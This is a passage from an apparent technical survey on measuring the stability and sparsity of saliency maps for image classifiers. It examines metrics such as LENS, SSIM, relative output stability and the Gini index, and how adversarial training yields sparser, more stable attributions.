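The measures so far do not take account of how large the perturbation was. According to Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola were the first to formalise a stability measure that does, in 2018. Their local Lipschitz score is the largest ratio of map change to input change:

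$$\max_{x' \in N_x} \frac{\|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\|}{\|x' - x\|}$$

Here $N_x$ is a set of images close to $x$ that receive the same predicted class. Max-sensitivity keeps only the numerator and limits the size of the perturbation instead:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le r} \|\phi(x + \delta) - \phi(x)\|$$

*Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (Chalasani, Chen and colleagues, 2020) defines the stability of integrated gradients almost identically, as the worst-case change in the ℓ1 norm.

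The Lipschitz ratio and max-sensitivity behave differently near a ReLU boundary. In the two-pixel classifier of the previous section, a perturbation of length 0.0141 changed the map from (2, 0) to (0, 2), a change of length 2.83, so the Lipschitz ratio is 200. From the image (0.501, 0.500), a perturbation a tenth as long changes the map by the same amount, so the ratio is 2,000. The ratio rises without limit closer to the boundary, so the result depends on how small a perturbation the researcher tries. Max-sensitivity stays at 2.83. With the softplus version at β = 10, the Lipschitz ratio is about 20 for both perturbations.

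Neither score corrects for the overall magnitude of the map. Doubling a network's logits doubles its vanilla gradients and both scores, without changing the predicted classes or the relative values within each map. Comparing networks therefore requires normalised maps.

### Measuring sparsity

The most common measure of map sparsity is the Gini index, which economists use for income inequality. Chalasani and colleagues take the absolute values of the scores and sort them from lowest to highest, $v_{(1)} \le \dots \le v_{(n)}$. The index is then

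$$G = 1 - 2 \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{v_{(k)}}{\|v\|_1} \cdot \frac{n - k + 0.5}{n}$$

$G$ is 0 if all pixels have the same score and $1 - 1/n$ if only one pixel has a nonzero score. Chalasani and colleagues give this maximum as exactly 1, which is nearly true for a large image, but for six pixels the maximum is 0.83. The example map has a Gini index of 0.47, and so do its shifted and reversed versions, because the formula does not depend on where the scores are. A large map of pure Gaussian noise has an index of about 0.41, so values slightly above that do not indicate much concentration.

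Hoyer sparsity compares the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms of the map:

$$H = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \|v\|_1 / \|v\|_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

Hoyer sparsity also runs from 0 for equal scores to 1 for a single nonzero score, and it is 0.40 for the example. *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (2008), by Hurley and Rickard, tested common measures against six properties that such a measure should have. Only the Gini index had all six. Hoyer sparsity failed the one that requires a measure to keep the same value when every entry is duplicated. Duplicating each pixel of the example leaves the Gini index at 0.47 but lowers Hoyer sparsity to 0.33. This difference matters when comparing images of different sizes, but both measures meet all the criteria for maps with the same number of pixels.

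Thresholded sparsity, which Lunk and colleagues report, is the share of scores whose absolute value is below a cutoff $t$:

$$T = \frac{1}{n} \, \big|\{\, i : |\phi_i| < t \,\}\big|$$

Half of the example's pixels fall below a cutoff of 0.12. Halving every score raises that share to 67%, although the map looks the same and its Gini index and Hoyer sparsity do not change. With a fixed cutoff, a network can therefore appear to have sparser maps just because its gradients are smaller.

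The Gini index also depends on the image. Images of handwritten digits are mostly black, and integrated gradients with a black baseline give every black pixel a score of zero, so even an ordinarily trained network can produce maps with a high Gini index. Chalasani and colleagues therefore report how much sparser a network's maps are than those of an ordinarily trained network on the same data.

### When the map moves by only a few pixels

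Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, argue that part of the fragility reported in the literature comes from the measures used. Ghorbani and colleagues used top-k intersection and rank correlation, and later work on defences adopted both. These measures compare maps pixel by pixel, so the score falls sharply when importance moves to a neighbouring pixel, even though a user looking at the heat map might not notice any difference.

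Their alternative, LENS, accepts near misses. Let $N_w(S)$ be all pixels within $w$ rows and $w$ columns of a pixel in $S$. With $S$ as the top $k$ pixels before the perturbation and $T$ as the top $k$ after it, the two LENS scores are

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|S \cap N_w(T)|}{k}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|T \cap N_w(S)|}{k}$$

Both measures equal the ordinary top-k intersection when $w = 0$. In the six-pixel example with $w = 1$ and no wrapping, both are 100% for the shifted map and 0% for the reversed one, which matches what a viewer would see. Before computing rank correlations, Kamath and colleagues replace each score with the average over its neighbourhood.

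They applied the top-k attack of Ghorbani and colleagues to integrated gradients on ordinarily trained networks. On MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), the top-100 intersection after the attack was near 40%, but LENS precision with $w = 1$ was above 90%. For one photograph of a flower, the top-1,000 intersection was 14%, and precision was 37% with $w = 1$ and 62% with $w = 2$. They also tried random sign perturbations on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. When they allowed a distance of three pixels, the overlap rose from 38% to 79% for vanilla gradient and from 26% to 71% for integrated gradients.

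Some of this increase would occur by chance. If two sets of 1,000 pixels are scattered at random over a 224 × 224 image, about 2% of one set will coincide with the other, but about 62% will lie within three pixels of it. On MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels, the figures for $k = 100$ and $w = 1$ are about 13% and roughly two thirds. Real top pixels cluster together, which lowers the chance level, but scores of 71% or 79% are still less reassuring than they look. A LENS score should be compared with a chance baseline computed for the same $k$, $w$ and image size.

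Kamath and colleagues also ran a survey in which participants saw a flower photograph with its original map and the map of a perturbed version, without knowing which was which. They counted 70% of the responses as agreeing with LENS and 30% as agreeing with top-k intersection. However, the scoring favoured LENS. A response counted for top-k only if the participant preferred the original map. It counted for LENS if the participant found the maps identical, found them different but both relevant to the image, or preferred the perturbed map.

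The attacks in these tests also target top-k intersection, so the LENS scores come from an attack designed for another measure. When Kamath and colleagues changed the attack to target LENS precision directly, it became weaker by both measures, and they conclude that such attacks may need fundamentally different ideas. Until someone finds a strong attack on LENS, high LENS scores are not evidence of worst-case stability.

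Their second proposal changes which pixels count as the top $k$. An algorithm picks the highest-scoring pixel, excludes its neighbours, picks the highest of the rest, and so on. This is meant to cover several important parts of an object when the top pixels would otherwise cluster in one. In the flower photograph, combining this selection with a distance of two pixels gave a recall of 95%. Spacing the pixels out also raises the chance level, because their neighbourhoods overlap less, and reduces sparsity in the visual sense, because the selected pixels no longer form a compact group.

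### When most of the map is empty

SSIM, by contrast, can make two maps look similar because of the regions where both are zero. In a window of such a region, all the means, variances and covariances are zero, so only the formula's constants remain. These cancel, giving a score of exactly 1.

Two maps of 224 × 224 pixels might each have ten bright pixels, with all twenty so far apart that no 7 × 7 window contains more than one. The window has 47,524 possible positions, and each bright pixel falls inside at most 49 of them. About 98% of the windows are therefore empty in both maps, and the average SSIM is at least 0.97 even though the top-10 intersection is zero.

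Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024) noticed this in their results in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*. They trained pairs of networks from different random starting points, with 10% of the training data exchanged, and compared the maps of each pair. One of their baselines, Sparsified SmoothGrad, removes low scores from a SmoothGrad map. Its maps had a high SSIM, but the top-k overlap showed that the highlighted regions were different, so they attribute the high SSIM to the maps' sparsity. They measured overlap with the Dice score, which is twice the number of shared pixels divided by the combined size of the two sets. This equals top-k intersection when both sets have $k$ pixels.

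Gong and colleagues observed the effect when comparing different networks on unperturbed images, but the arithmetic also applies to attacks. It matters for any claim that sparsity improves stability, because sparser maps can get a higher SSIM without being more stable. If only a few pixels are bright, they can move anywhere in the image and barely lower the SSIM.

### When the output barely moves

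Agarwal and colleagues objected to the local Lipschitz score because it assumes that a network treats two similar images in the same way. In a small network with 100 hidden units, they found perturbed inputs that kept their class although their internal activations had moved close to those of the other class. A faithful map should change in such a case. They proposed three relative stability scores, all of the form

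$$\max_{x' \in N_x} \frac{\left\| \dfrac{\phi(x) - \phi(x')}{\phi(x)} \right\|}{\max(\Delta, \epsilon_{\min})}$$

The division in the numerator is pixel by pixel, so each change counts as a fraction of that pixel's original score. Higher values mean less stability. The scores differ in Δ, the quantity that the change in the map is compared with:

- Relative input stability (RIS) uses the relative change in the input, $\|(x - x')/x\|$.
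- Relative representation stability (RRS) uses the relative change in the activations of an internal layer, $\|(h(x) - h(x'))/h(x)\|$.
- Relative output stability (ROS) uses the change in the logits, $\|z(x) - z(x')\|$.

Despite its name, ROS divides by the absolute change in the logits, not the relative change. The small number $\epsilon_{\min}$ only prevents division by zero. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) describes ROS in terms of logits, and Bhusal and colleagues use the same formula. But *From Movements to Metrics* (2024), a paper on recognising human activities from skeleton data, describes it in terms of the predicted probability. The two versions can give very different scores. With two classes, raising the logits from (10, 0) to (12, 0) changes them by 2 but raises the probability of the predicted class by only 0.00004. For the same change in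 the map, the probability version would give a score about 50,000 times as high, provided $\epsilon_{\min}$ is too small to affect either denominator.

The denominator can make a more stable network look worse. Suppose that under some perturbation the relative change in one network's map has a norm of 0.2 and its logits move by 0.5, so its ROS is 0.4. In a second network, the map changes by 0.1 and the logits move by 0.05. The second network is more stable in both respects, yet its ROS is 2, five times as high. A training method that makes logits less sensitive to perturbations, as adversarial training aims to do, will therefore raise ROS unless it reduces the change in the map by at least the same factor.

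The scale of the logits has a similar effect. Doubling all of them halves ROS without changing the predicted classes or the relative changes in the vanilla gradient. A network with smaller logits therefore gets a worse score even if its maps are identical after normalisation.

Whether this is a flaw depends on what one wants to know. An attribution attack changes the map while leaving the output almost unchanged, and ROS is designed to be high in that case. ROS measures how much the map changes for a given change in the output, whereas a doctor relying on the map would care how much it changes for a given perturbation. Under an attack that holds the logits nearly fixed, as that of Dombrowski and colleagues does, ROS would mainly reflect how little the attacker let the logits change.

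The numerator is a problem for sparse maps. In the six-pixel example, the last score changes from 0 to 0.05, so its relative change is infinite. Replacing the 0 with 0.001 makes the norm of the relative changes about 49, compared with 1.8 without that pixel. Software has to avoid dividing by zero, and in a sparse map with thousands of scores near zero, the result may depend heavily on how it does so.

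SSIM can therefore overstate the stability of sparse maps, and ROS can understate it. Bhusal and colleagues found that adversarial training made maps sparser, raised their SSIM under random noise and worsened their ROS. Both biases would push the scores in those directions, but this does not show how much of the change they explain.

### Random noise and lost accuracy

The Lipschitz and relative stability scores take a maximum over nearby inputs, which researchers often estimate from random samples. Agarwal and colleagues drew 50 perturbed copies of each input, using Gaussian noise for continuous features. They used three tables of credit, court and census records, with far fewer features than an image has pixels. SmoothGrad had the best ROS and RRS stability scores of the seven methods they compared, one of which was a control that assigned importance at random. This result describes average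 behaviour under noise and does not show how stable SmoothGrad would be against an attacker.

In a large image, random sampling can greatly underestimate the worst case. Suppose a network's gradient changes only along one direction in the space of images. An attacker can put the whole perturbation along that direction, but a random perturbation of the same ℓ2 length typically has only $1/\sqrt{n}$ of its length there, where $n$ is now the number of input values. For a 224 × 224 colour image, that is 1/388. Taking the largest of 50 random trials raises the estimate by a factor of about 2.5, but it is still about 150 times too small. In real networks the gradient changes along many directions, so the gap is usually narrower.

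Top-k intersection can completely hide the difference between random noise and an attack. Kamath and colleagues report that random noise can look as strong as an attack by this measure, whereas Ghorbani and colleagues found that their attacks did much more damage than random sign perturbations. If noise alone displaces most of the top pixels, an attack can displace few more. Such a result reflects the measure's sensitivity and is not evidence that the network is safe from attacks.

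A network's saliency maps can also be perfectly stable when its predictions are useless. The map of a linear classifier, for example, never changes, however poor its predictions are. After replacing the activation functions of a trained ResNet-50, Mehrpanah and colleagues report a sensitivity of 0.00, the best possible score, and an accuracy of 10% on ten classes, no better than guessing. They warn against relying on a single stability measure, or on several correlated ones.

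### What a fair comparison must report

Measuring instability starts with specifying the attack, including which difference between maps it maximises, how many steps it takes, and how it keeps the prediction fixed. Mehrpanah and colleagues use the same attack and settings for every network and always include a network trained without special measures. Their attack subtracts a penalty for changes in the log-probabilities to keep the prediction roughly fixed.

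A perturbation budget is meaningful only with a norm and a pixel scale. Kamath and colleagues allowed changes of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on flower photographs, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The MNIST budget is almost ten times as large, so the results for the two datasets do not show which kind of image has more stable maps.

A study should state how it normalises maps, including whether it keeps the signs of the scores. If a map changes from (2, 0) to (−2, 0), the cosine similarity is −1 with signs and 1 without them. The study should also state how it treats colour channels and whether it uses logits or log-probabilities.

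Papers should report accuracy and how the test images were chosen alongside every stability score. Bhusal and colleagues averaged their explanation measures over 1,000 images that all the compared networks classified correctly. This keeps one network's mistakes from distorting the comparison, but it hides how often each network is wrong, so they report accuracy separately.

Faithfulness requires a test of its own, because a map can be stable and still highlight the wrong pixels. Bhusal and colleagues use ROAD, which removes the highest-scoring pixels in steps and fills the gaps with values estimated from neighbouring pixels plus some noise, so that the altered images still resemble normal ones. If $f(x^{(k)})$ is the network's output after step $k$, the score over $L$ steps is

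$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \sum_{k=1}^{L} \left( f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right)$$

A fast drop can mean that the map highlights pixels the network relies on, or that the network performs badly when any pixels are missing. A comparison between networks should therefore include the drop after removing pixels at random. Gong and colleagues use DiffROAR, which compares the predictive information left in a dataset after removing the highest-scoring pixels with that left after removing the lowest-scoring ones.

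The last item is sparsity, preferably measured as the Gini index of the same normalised maps. If two networks differ in sparsity, a gap between their SSIM or ROS scores may be an artefact of the measure. Top-k intersection or cosine similarity under the same attack can then help show whether the important pixels have moved.

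## The case for adversarial training

The objective of adversarial training concerns only predictions, but the method has a stronger claim than any other remedy to producing robust predictions, sparse maps and stable maps together. The argument that it produces sparse maps is largely mathematical, while the argument for stability rests mostly on experiments, because the one theorem that appears to cover stability concerns the loss more than the map.

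### From a bounded attack to an ℓ1 penalty

If the budget is small, the loss is close to linear over the range that an attacker can reach:

$$L(x + \delta) \approx L(x) + \delta \cdot \nabla_x L(x)$$

As with any linear score, the worst ℓ∞ perturbation adds ε times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x + \delta) \approx L(x) + \varepsilon \, \|\nabla_x L(x)\|_1$$

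To first order, adversarial training is ordinary training plus a penalty on the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient. Gong and colleagues build a family of training methods on this result.

Unlike an ℓ2 penalty, an ℓ1 penalty encourages sparsity. Suppose a linear score must differ by 1 between two images, which differ by 1 in one pixel and by 0.8 in another. The weights with the smallest ℓ1 norm are (1, 0), which use only the first pixel, while those with the smallest ℓ2 norm are (0.61, 0.49), which use both.

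The penalty applies to the gradient of the loss, whereas a saliency map shows the gradient of a class score. For the usual cross-entropy loss, $L = -\log f$, where $f$ is now the probability of the correct class. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x L = -\frac{1}{f} \nabla_x f, \qquad \text{so the penalty is} \quad \frac{\varepsilon}{f} \, \|\nabla_x f\|_1$$

Gong and colleagues print the weight as $f$ instead of $1/f$. The two are close when $f$ is near 1, but at $f = 0.5$ the correct weight is 2 and the printed one is 0.5. The error does not affect the argument for sparsity, since either weight multiplies every pixel's derivative by the same positive number.

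The penalty on a map made from logits is weaker for images the network classifies confidently. With two classes, $f$ depends only on the difference $z$ between the logits, and the loss gradient is $-(1 - f) \nabla_x z$. At $f = 0.99$, the penalty on the gradient of $z$ is a hundredth of $\varepsilon \|\nabla_x z\|_1$.

Gong and colleagues also show that the error of the linear approximation is at most λ/2 times the squared ℓ2 length of the perturbation, where λ limits how fast the loss gradient changes. Under an ℓ∞ budget of $\varepsilon$, that length can reach $\varepsilon \sqrt{n}$ for $n$ input values. For a colour image 224 pixels square and a budget of 1/255, the maximum length is about 1.5, so the error can be as large as 1.2λ. The bound is therefore small only for a network whose gradient already changes slowly, which is the property that makes a saliency map stable.

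A network can also lower the ℓ1 norm by shrinking its whole gradient, which leaves the map no sparser. Showing that adversarial training concentrates a map requires either a more detailed analysis or a measure that ignores scale, such as the Gini index or Hoyer sparsity.

### How weak features lose their weights

Chalasani and colleagues supply the more detailed analysis for one-layer models such as logistic regression. The label $y$ is 1 or −1, and the loss is $g(-y \, w \cdot x)$, where $g$ is convex and never decreases. The worst perturbation moves feature $i$ by $-y \, \varepsilon \, \text{sgn}(w_i)$, and the adversarial loss is

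$$g\big(\varepsilon \|w\|_1 - y \, w \cdot x\big)$$

Here the ℓ1 norm appears without any approximation. To see what it does to individual weights, they define the strength of a feature as $a_i = \mathbb{E}[y x_i]$, the average product of the feature and the label. Their Theorem 3.1 describes the average effect of one training step on a weight that is not zero. If a positive change means that the weight moves away from zero, then

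$$\text{expected change} \;\le\; \overline{g'} \, \big[ a_i \, \text{sgn}(w_i) - \varepsilon \big]$$

The factor $\overline{g'}$ is the average slope of the loss. It is never negative and is usually large early in training, when the model fits poorly. The table gives the part in square brackets for two features whose weights have the correct sign.

| Feature strength | Ordinary training, ε = 0 | Adversarial training, ε = 0.1 |
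|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | at most +0.5 | at most +0.4 |
| 0.05 | at most +0.05 | at most −0.05 |

Under adversarial training, the weight of the weak feature shrinks on average. An attacker who can move every feature by 0.1 can more than cancel an average signal of 0.05, so relying on that feature does more harm than good. The +0.4 is only an upper bound, but it becomes exact as a weight approaches zero, so a small weight on the strong feature does grow. A weight with the wrong sign shrinks faster than under ordinary training, however strong its feature is.

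In the special case where a weight is exactly zero, its expected change is $\overline{g'} a_i$, which moves it away from zero, so weak features end up with weights that fluctuate near zero.

The theorem assumes that the features are independent once the label is known, which is not true of neighbouring pixels. Chalasani and colleagues suggest grouping related features into independent clusters, but leave this to future work. They also analyse a single average training step rather than the weights at the end of training, which they describe as much harder to analyse.

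Their Lemma 4.1 connects the weights to the map. In a one-layer model $F(x) = A(w \cdot x)$, the gradient is a multiple of $w$ at every image, so its average along the line from the baseline $u$ is a multiple of $w$ as well. Completeness then fixes the multiple:

$$\phi_{\text{IG},i}(x) = \big[F(x) - F(u)\big] \, \frac{(x_i - u_i) \, w_i}{w \cdot (x - u)}$$

In these models, integrated gradients divides the change in output among the pixels in proportion to each pixel's weight times its difference from the baseline. If the weights are (0.6, 0.2, 0), all three pixels differ from the baseline by 1, and the output rises by 0.4, the scores are 0.3, 0.1 and 0. A pixel with zero weight scores zero, so sparse weights give sparse integrated gradients.

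The experiments used logistic regression on two tabular datasets and convolutional networks on two datasets of small images. The theorem does not apply to the convolutional networks. The gains are increases in the average Gini index of integrated gradients compared with ordinary training.

| Data | Model | ε | Gini gain | Accuracy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | Logistic regression | 0.1 | 0.07 | 1.5% |
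| Spam emails | Logistic regression | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.9% |
| MNIST | Convolutional | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Convolutional | 0.3 | 0.06 | 4.7% |

On the two image sets, the gain was also several times the gain from an ℓ1 penalty on the weights. Bhusal and colleagues found that maps became sparser on all three of their image sets.

### What the stability theorem covers

Theorem 5.1 of Chalasani and colleagues is the closest thing to a proof that adversarial training stabilises maps. It holds for the same one-layer models. Let $\text{IG}(x, x')$ be the integrated gradients of the loss along the line between an image and its perturbed version. Then

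$$L(x) + \max_{\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|\text{IG}(x, x')\|_1 = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x + \delta)$$

The left side of the equation is ordinary training with an added term that the paper describes as encouraging stable explanations, and the right side is adversarial training. The proof uses Lemma 4.1. Because $g$ is convex, the added term is largest when every pixel moves by ε in the direction that raises the loss. All entries of $\text{IG}(x, x')$ are then nonnegative, and they add up to the rise in the loss, $g(\varepsilon \|w\|_1 - y \, w \cdot x) - g(-y \, w \cdot x)$. Adding $L(x)$ to this rise gives the adversarial loss.

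The added term, however, is $\text{IG}(x, x')$ rather than the difference between the maps of $x$ and $x'$, which a user compares using the same baseline for both. Chalasani and colleagues begin with that difference and then replace it with $\text{IG}(x, x')$, arguing that the two are intuitively "not too different". They are identical for a linear function but can differ in other cases, even within the class of models that the theorem covers.

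The stability term can be zero even when the saliency map changes. This happens with the loss $\max(0, 1 - x_1 - x_2)$ for an image with label 1 and a black baseline. The loss falls from 1 at the baseline to 0 at $x = (1, 1)$, and integrated gradients divide this drop equally between the two pixels, giving the map (−0.5, −0.5). At $x' = (1.1, 0.9)$, the map is (−0.55, −0.45). The loss is zero everywhere on the line between the two images, so $\text{IG}(x, x')$ is (0, 0). No perturbation of $x$ within a budget of 0.1 raises the loss above zero, so the stability term is also zero.

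The change here is small, but models with more units can produce a far larger one. For the two-pixel classifier $f(x) = \max(2x_1, 2x_2)$, moving from (0.51, 0.50) to (0.50, 0.51) changes the integrated gradients from (1.02, 0) to (0, 1.02), an ℓ1 change of 2.04. Between the two images, the first pixel falls by 0.01 and the second rises by 0.01, so the substitute $\text{IG}(x, x')$ is (−0.01, 0.01), and its norm of 0.02 is about a hundred times too small.

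Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, show how much of the theorem carries over to deeper networks. They train with a penalty on the size of $\text{IG}(x, x')$ and consider several ways to measure that size. If the size is the sum of the entries, completeness makes the penalty equal to the change in the loss, and the result is exactly adversarial training, for any network. But positive and negative entries cancel in a sum, and in the two-pixel example they add up to zero. They therefore conclude that adversarial training may give only weak control over attributions.

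Positive and negative entries cannot cancel under the ℓ1 norm. This makes no difference in a one-layer model, where the worst perturbation gives all entries the same sign, which is why the theorem holds there. It can matter in deeper networks. On four image datasets, networks trained with Chen and colleagues' objectives had consistently more stable maps under attack than adversarially trained networks, with comparable prediction robustness.

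### Shaping the map through the attack

The ℓ∞ budget is one choice among many. Gong and colleagues let the attacker use any perturbation but subtract a cost $h(\delta)$ from the loss. To first order, the attacker's best result is

$$\max_\delta \big\{ \delta \cdot \nabla_x L - h(\delta) \big\} = h^\star(\nabla_x L)$$

The function $h^\star$ is the Fenchel conjugate of $h$. For convex functions the relation works in both directions, so one can choose a penalty for the saliency map and derive the attack to train against. A hard ℓ∞ budget corresponds to an $h$ that is zero inside the budget and infinite outside it.

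| Limit or cost on the attack | Resulting penalty on the loss gradient | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Each pixel changes by at most ε | $\varepsilon \lVert \nabla L \rVert_1$ | Few pixels |
| Each patch changes by an ℓ2 length of at most ε | ε times the sum of the ℓ2 norms of the patches | Few patches |
| No cost up to $\varepsilon_1$ per pixel, then a quadratic cost | $\varepsilon_1 \lVert \nabla L \rVert_1 + \varepsilon_2 \lVert \nabla L \rVert_2^2$ | Sparse but steadier maps |

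The penalty on patches is called a group norm. With patches of two pixels, the gradients (3, 4, 0, 0) and (3, 0, 4, 0) have the same ℓ1 norm of 7, but their group norms are 5 and 7. Training therefore favours maps whose bright pixels are next to each other.

The combined penalty in the last row is the elastic net. A pixel with derivative $g$ changes by $\varepsilon_1 \text{sgn}(g) + 2 \varepsilon_2 g$, so pixels with larger derivatives change more. With $\varepsilon_1 = 0.01$, $\varepsilon_2 = 0.05$ and $g = 0.2$, the pixel changes by 0.03 and contributes 0.004 to the penalty. The squared term makes the penalty strongly convex, which Gong and colleagues expect to stabilise the choice of highlighted pixels.

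Adversarial training can also pull a saliency map towards a chosen region. Using photographs of 200 bird species, Gong and colleagues perturbed the pixels that human experts had ignored to raise the loss, and the pixels that the experts had looked at to lower it. The overlap between the top 5% of the saliency map and the top 5% of the experts' gaze map rose from 33% to 51%, while accuracy fell from 67.6% to 65.0%. In the supplement, they report that an ℓ2 penalty without gaze weights never raised the overlap above 34.2%, so the effect depends on how the attack is weighted across pixels.

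### Attacked and retrained networks

The main tests used EfficientNet-B0, a convolutional network, on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The table shows selected results. A higher DiffROAR score means greater faithfulness.

| Training | Gini index | Accuracy | DiffROAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.47 | 89.0% | 1.81 |
| ℓ1, ε = 0.01 | 0.57 | 90.5% | 2.95 |
| ℓ1, ε = 0.05 | 0.62 | 84.1% | 2.12 |
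| ℓ1, ε = 0.10 | 0.66 | 78.9% | 1.97 |
| Group norm, ε = 0.10 | 0.50 | 86.8% | 2.57 |
| Group norm, ε = 1.00 | 0.53 | 83.8% | 0.40 |
| Elastic net, 0.01 and 0.05 | 0.57 | 87.7% | 3.24 |

Gong and colleagues rescaled the images to a standard deviation of 1 before applying these budgets, so the budgets are not on the 0–1 pixel scale. A budget of 0.01 probably corresponds to less than one step on the 0–255 scale. At that strength, maps became sparser and more faithful with no loss of accuracy. Larger budgets made them sparser still, but accuracy fell by up to 10 points and most of the gain in faithfulness disappeared. The strongest group-norm penalty produced maps that were sparser but clearly less faithful than those from standard training.

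On artificial images with known distinguishing features, ℓ1 training raised the share of those features that the map highlighted from 44% to 65%. It also raised the share of highlighted pixels that were correct from 16% to 31%.

Gong and colleagues then attacked the vanilla gradient maps of 500 test images, using an ℓ2-bounded attack from *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019). The attack is designed to push the highest-scoring 40% of pixels out of the top 40%. The maps of adversarially trained networks changed much less than those of standard networks, even when SmoothGrad was applied to the standard networks. The elastic net and group norm versions did slightly better than the ℓ1 version.

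SSIM can overstate the stability of sparse maps, but the top-k intersection also improved. Sparsity should, if anything, have lowered it, because many of the top 40% of pixels in a sparse map score close to zero and a small change can reorder them. The test is still coarse. Two unrelated maps would share about 40% of their top pixels by chance, and the highest-scoring 1% could move anywhere within the top 40% without affecting the result.

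Gong and colleagues compared pairs of separately trained networks and found that adversarial training made the saliency maps in each pair more alike, with the elastic net performing best. This is useful to anyone who retrains a model and does not want its explanations to depend on chance, but it is not evidence about attribution attacks.

Adding the same penalties directly to the loss left the maps unstructured, although it should have worked as well as adversarial training if the first-order derivation were the whole explanation. Gong and colleagues attribute the failure to the difficulty of optimising such an objective. The evidence consists of example images, and it does not establish whether adversarial training is easier to optimise or has an effect that the linear approximation omits.

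Training on images with Gaussian noise produced cleaner maps than standard training, but Gong and colleagues judged them much worse than those from adversarial training, so the direction of the perturbation matters. Replacing the single-step attack with a seven-step one made the ℓ1 maps less sparse and the elastic-net maps sparser. The ℓ1 result fits the derivation, because a single step follows the linear approximation exactly, while several steps can also follow the curvature. The elastic-net result does not fit, and Gong and colleagues suggest that this is because the elastic net's smoother cost function is easier to optimise.

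### Which classifier remains as the budget shrinks

More recently, Lunk and colleagues extended the theory from one-layer models to two-layer ReLU networks. They consider two classes, labelled 0 and 1, and an objective with three parts:

$$\text{average loss} \;+\; \varepsilon \, \text{TV}_\varepsilon(f) \;+\; \lambda \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i \big( a_i^2 + \|w_i\|_2^2 \big)$$

The last part is weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. The middle part, a total variation, measures how far an attacker can push the output in the wrong direction. It is the largest rise in $f$ within the budget for an image of class 0, or the largest fall for an image of class 1, divided by ε in both cases. If the loss is $|f(x) - y|$ and the outputs lie between 0 and 1, the first two parts add up to the adversarial loss. For cross-entropy, the objective is closely related to adversarial training but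 not equivalent to it.

The theorem describes what happens as the number of training images and hidden units grows while ε and λ shrink to zero. The argument has three steps:

1. As ε shrinks, the largest rise within the budget divided by ε approaches the steepest slope. For an ℓ∞ budget, this is the ℓ1 norm of the gradient.
2. Dividing the whole objective by ε does not change which network minimises it, but any avoidable loss now counts for more and more. In the limit, only classifiers with the lowest achievable loss remain.
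3. Several classifiers may tie for the lowest loss. Among them, the limit minimises the sum of the average gradient norm and a measure of complexity:

$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_1 \, d\mu(x) + \alpha \, [f]_{\mathcal{B}}$$

Here μ is the distribution of images, α is the limit of λ/ε, and $[f]_{\mathcal{B}}$, the Barron semi-norm, is the smallest weight decay penalty needed to represent $f$ with a two-layer network of any width. For a linear classifier, the sum is $\|w\|_1 + \alpha \|w\|_2$, which favours sparse weights.

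Adversarial training with a tiny budget acts as a tie-breaker between equally good decision boundaries. Lunk and colleagues illustrated this with 1,000 points in a plane. Points in a central square had an equal chance of getting either label, so any boundary through the square was equally good. Ordinary training produced a jagged boundary that followed the random labels. Adversarial training and the total-variation objective both produced short, simple boundaries with stretches parallel to the axes, where the gradient has only one nonzero component. With ℓ2 attacks, the boundaries were just as simple but ran diagonally.

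The theorem's assumptions are restrictive. The network has two layers, and weight decay must shrink at the same rate as the budget. One permitted schedule has as many hidden units as training images, $n$, and sets both λ and ε to $n^{-1/3}$, so a million images correspond to a budget of 0.01. Training must also find an optimal or nearly optimal network, and every point in the input space must have a positive probability density, although natural images probably fill only a small part of that space. For deep networks, the theory gives a reason to expect sparse maps but does not prove that they will occur.

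### Sparsity depends on the norm of the attack

Lunk and colleagues tested whether deeper networks behave as the theory predicts by training ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with different budgets, using five random seeds for each, and by measuring publicly available ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet. In both cases, adversarial training lowered the ℓ1 norm of the gradients, and Hoyer sparsity rose with the budget. Because Hoyer sparsity ignores scale, smaller gradients alone cannot explain the rise. Networks trained with small budgets had sparser gradients than ordinary networks and were about as accurate on unperturbed images.

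The sizes of the effects vary. In a two-layer network with 4,096 hidden units that distinguished frogs from ships, average Hoyer sparsity was 0.12 after ordinary training, 0.20 after adversarial training and 0.22 with the total-variation objective. A set of 3,072 independent Gaussian values, one for each colour value in a CIFAR-10 image, has a Hoyer sparsity of about 0.21. Adversarial training therefore made these maps more concentrated, but only about as concentrated as random noise. On ImageNet, too, most gradient components were very small after adversarial training, but very few were exactly zero.

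An ablation gives the clearest evidence of what causes sparsity. Increasing weight decay without adversarial training barely changed Hoyer sparsity. Adversarial training with ℓ2 attacks changed robust accuracy and the ℓ1 norm of the gradients but did not raise Hoyer sparsity, which fell somewhat at larger budgets. The duality predicts this, because the ℓ2 norm is its own dual and does not favour sparse vectors. The results also show that sparsity depends on training against ℓ∞ attacks, so robust training does not always produce sparse maps.

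Lunk and colleagues also computed maps for the wrong classes, such as which pixels in a photograph of a hummingbird affected the logits for "goldfish" and "tennis ball". Adversarially trained networks gave sparser, more structured maps for these classes as well. The cleanness of a map is therefore partly a general property of the network, and does not show that the highlighted pixels support the predicted class.

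### Robustness and maps that resemble the image

Adversarially trained networks often have maps in which the outline of the object is visible. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, explain this with a simple geometric relation. They define robustness at an image as the ℓ2 distance to the nearest image with a different predicted class, and alignment as

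$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|x \cdot \nabla f(x)|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_2}$$

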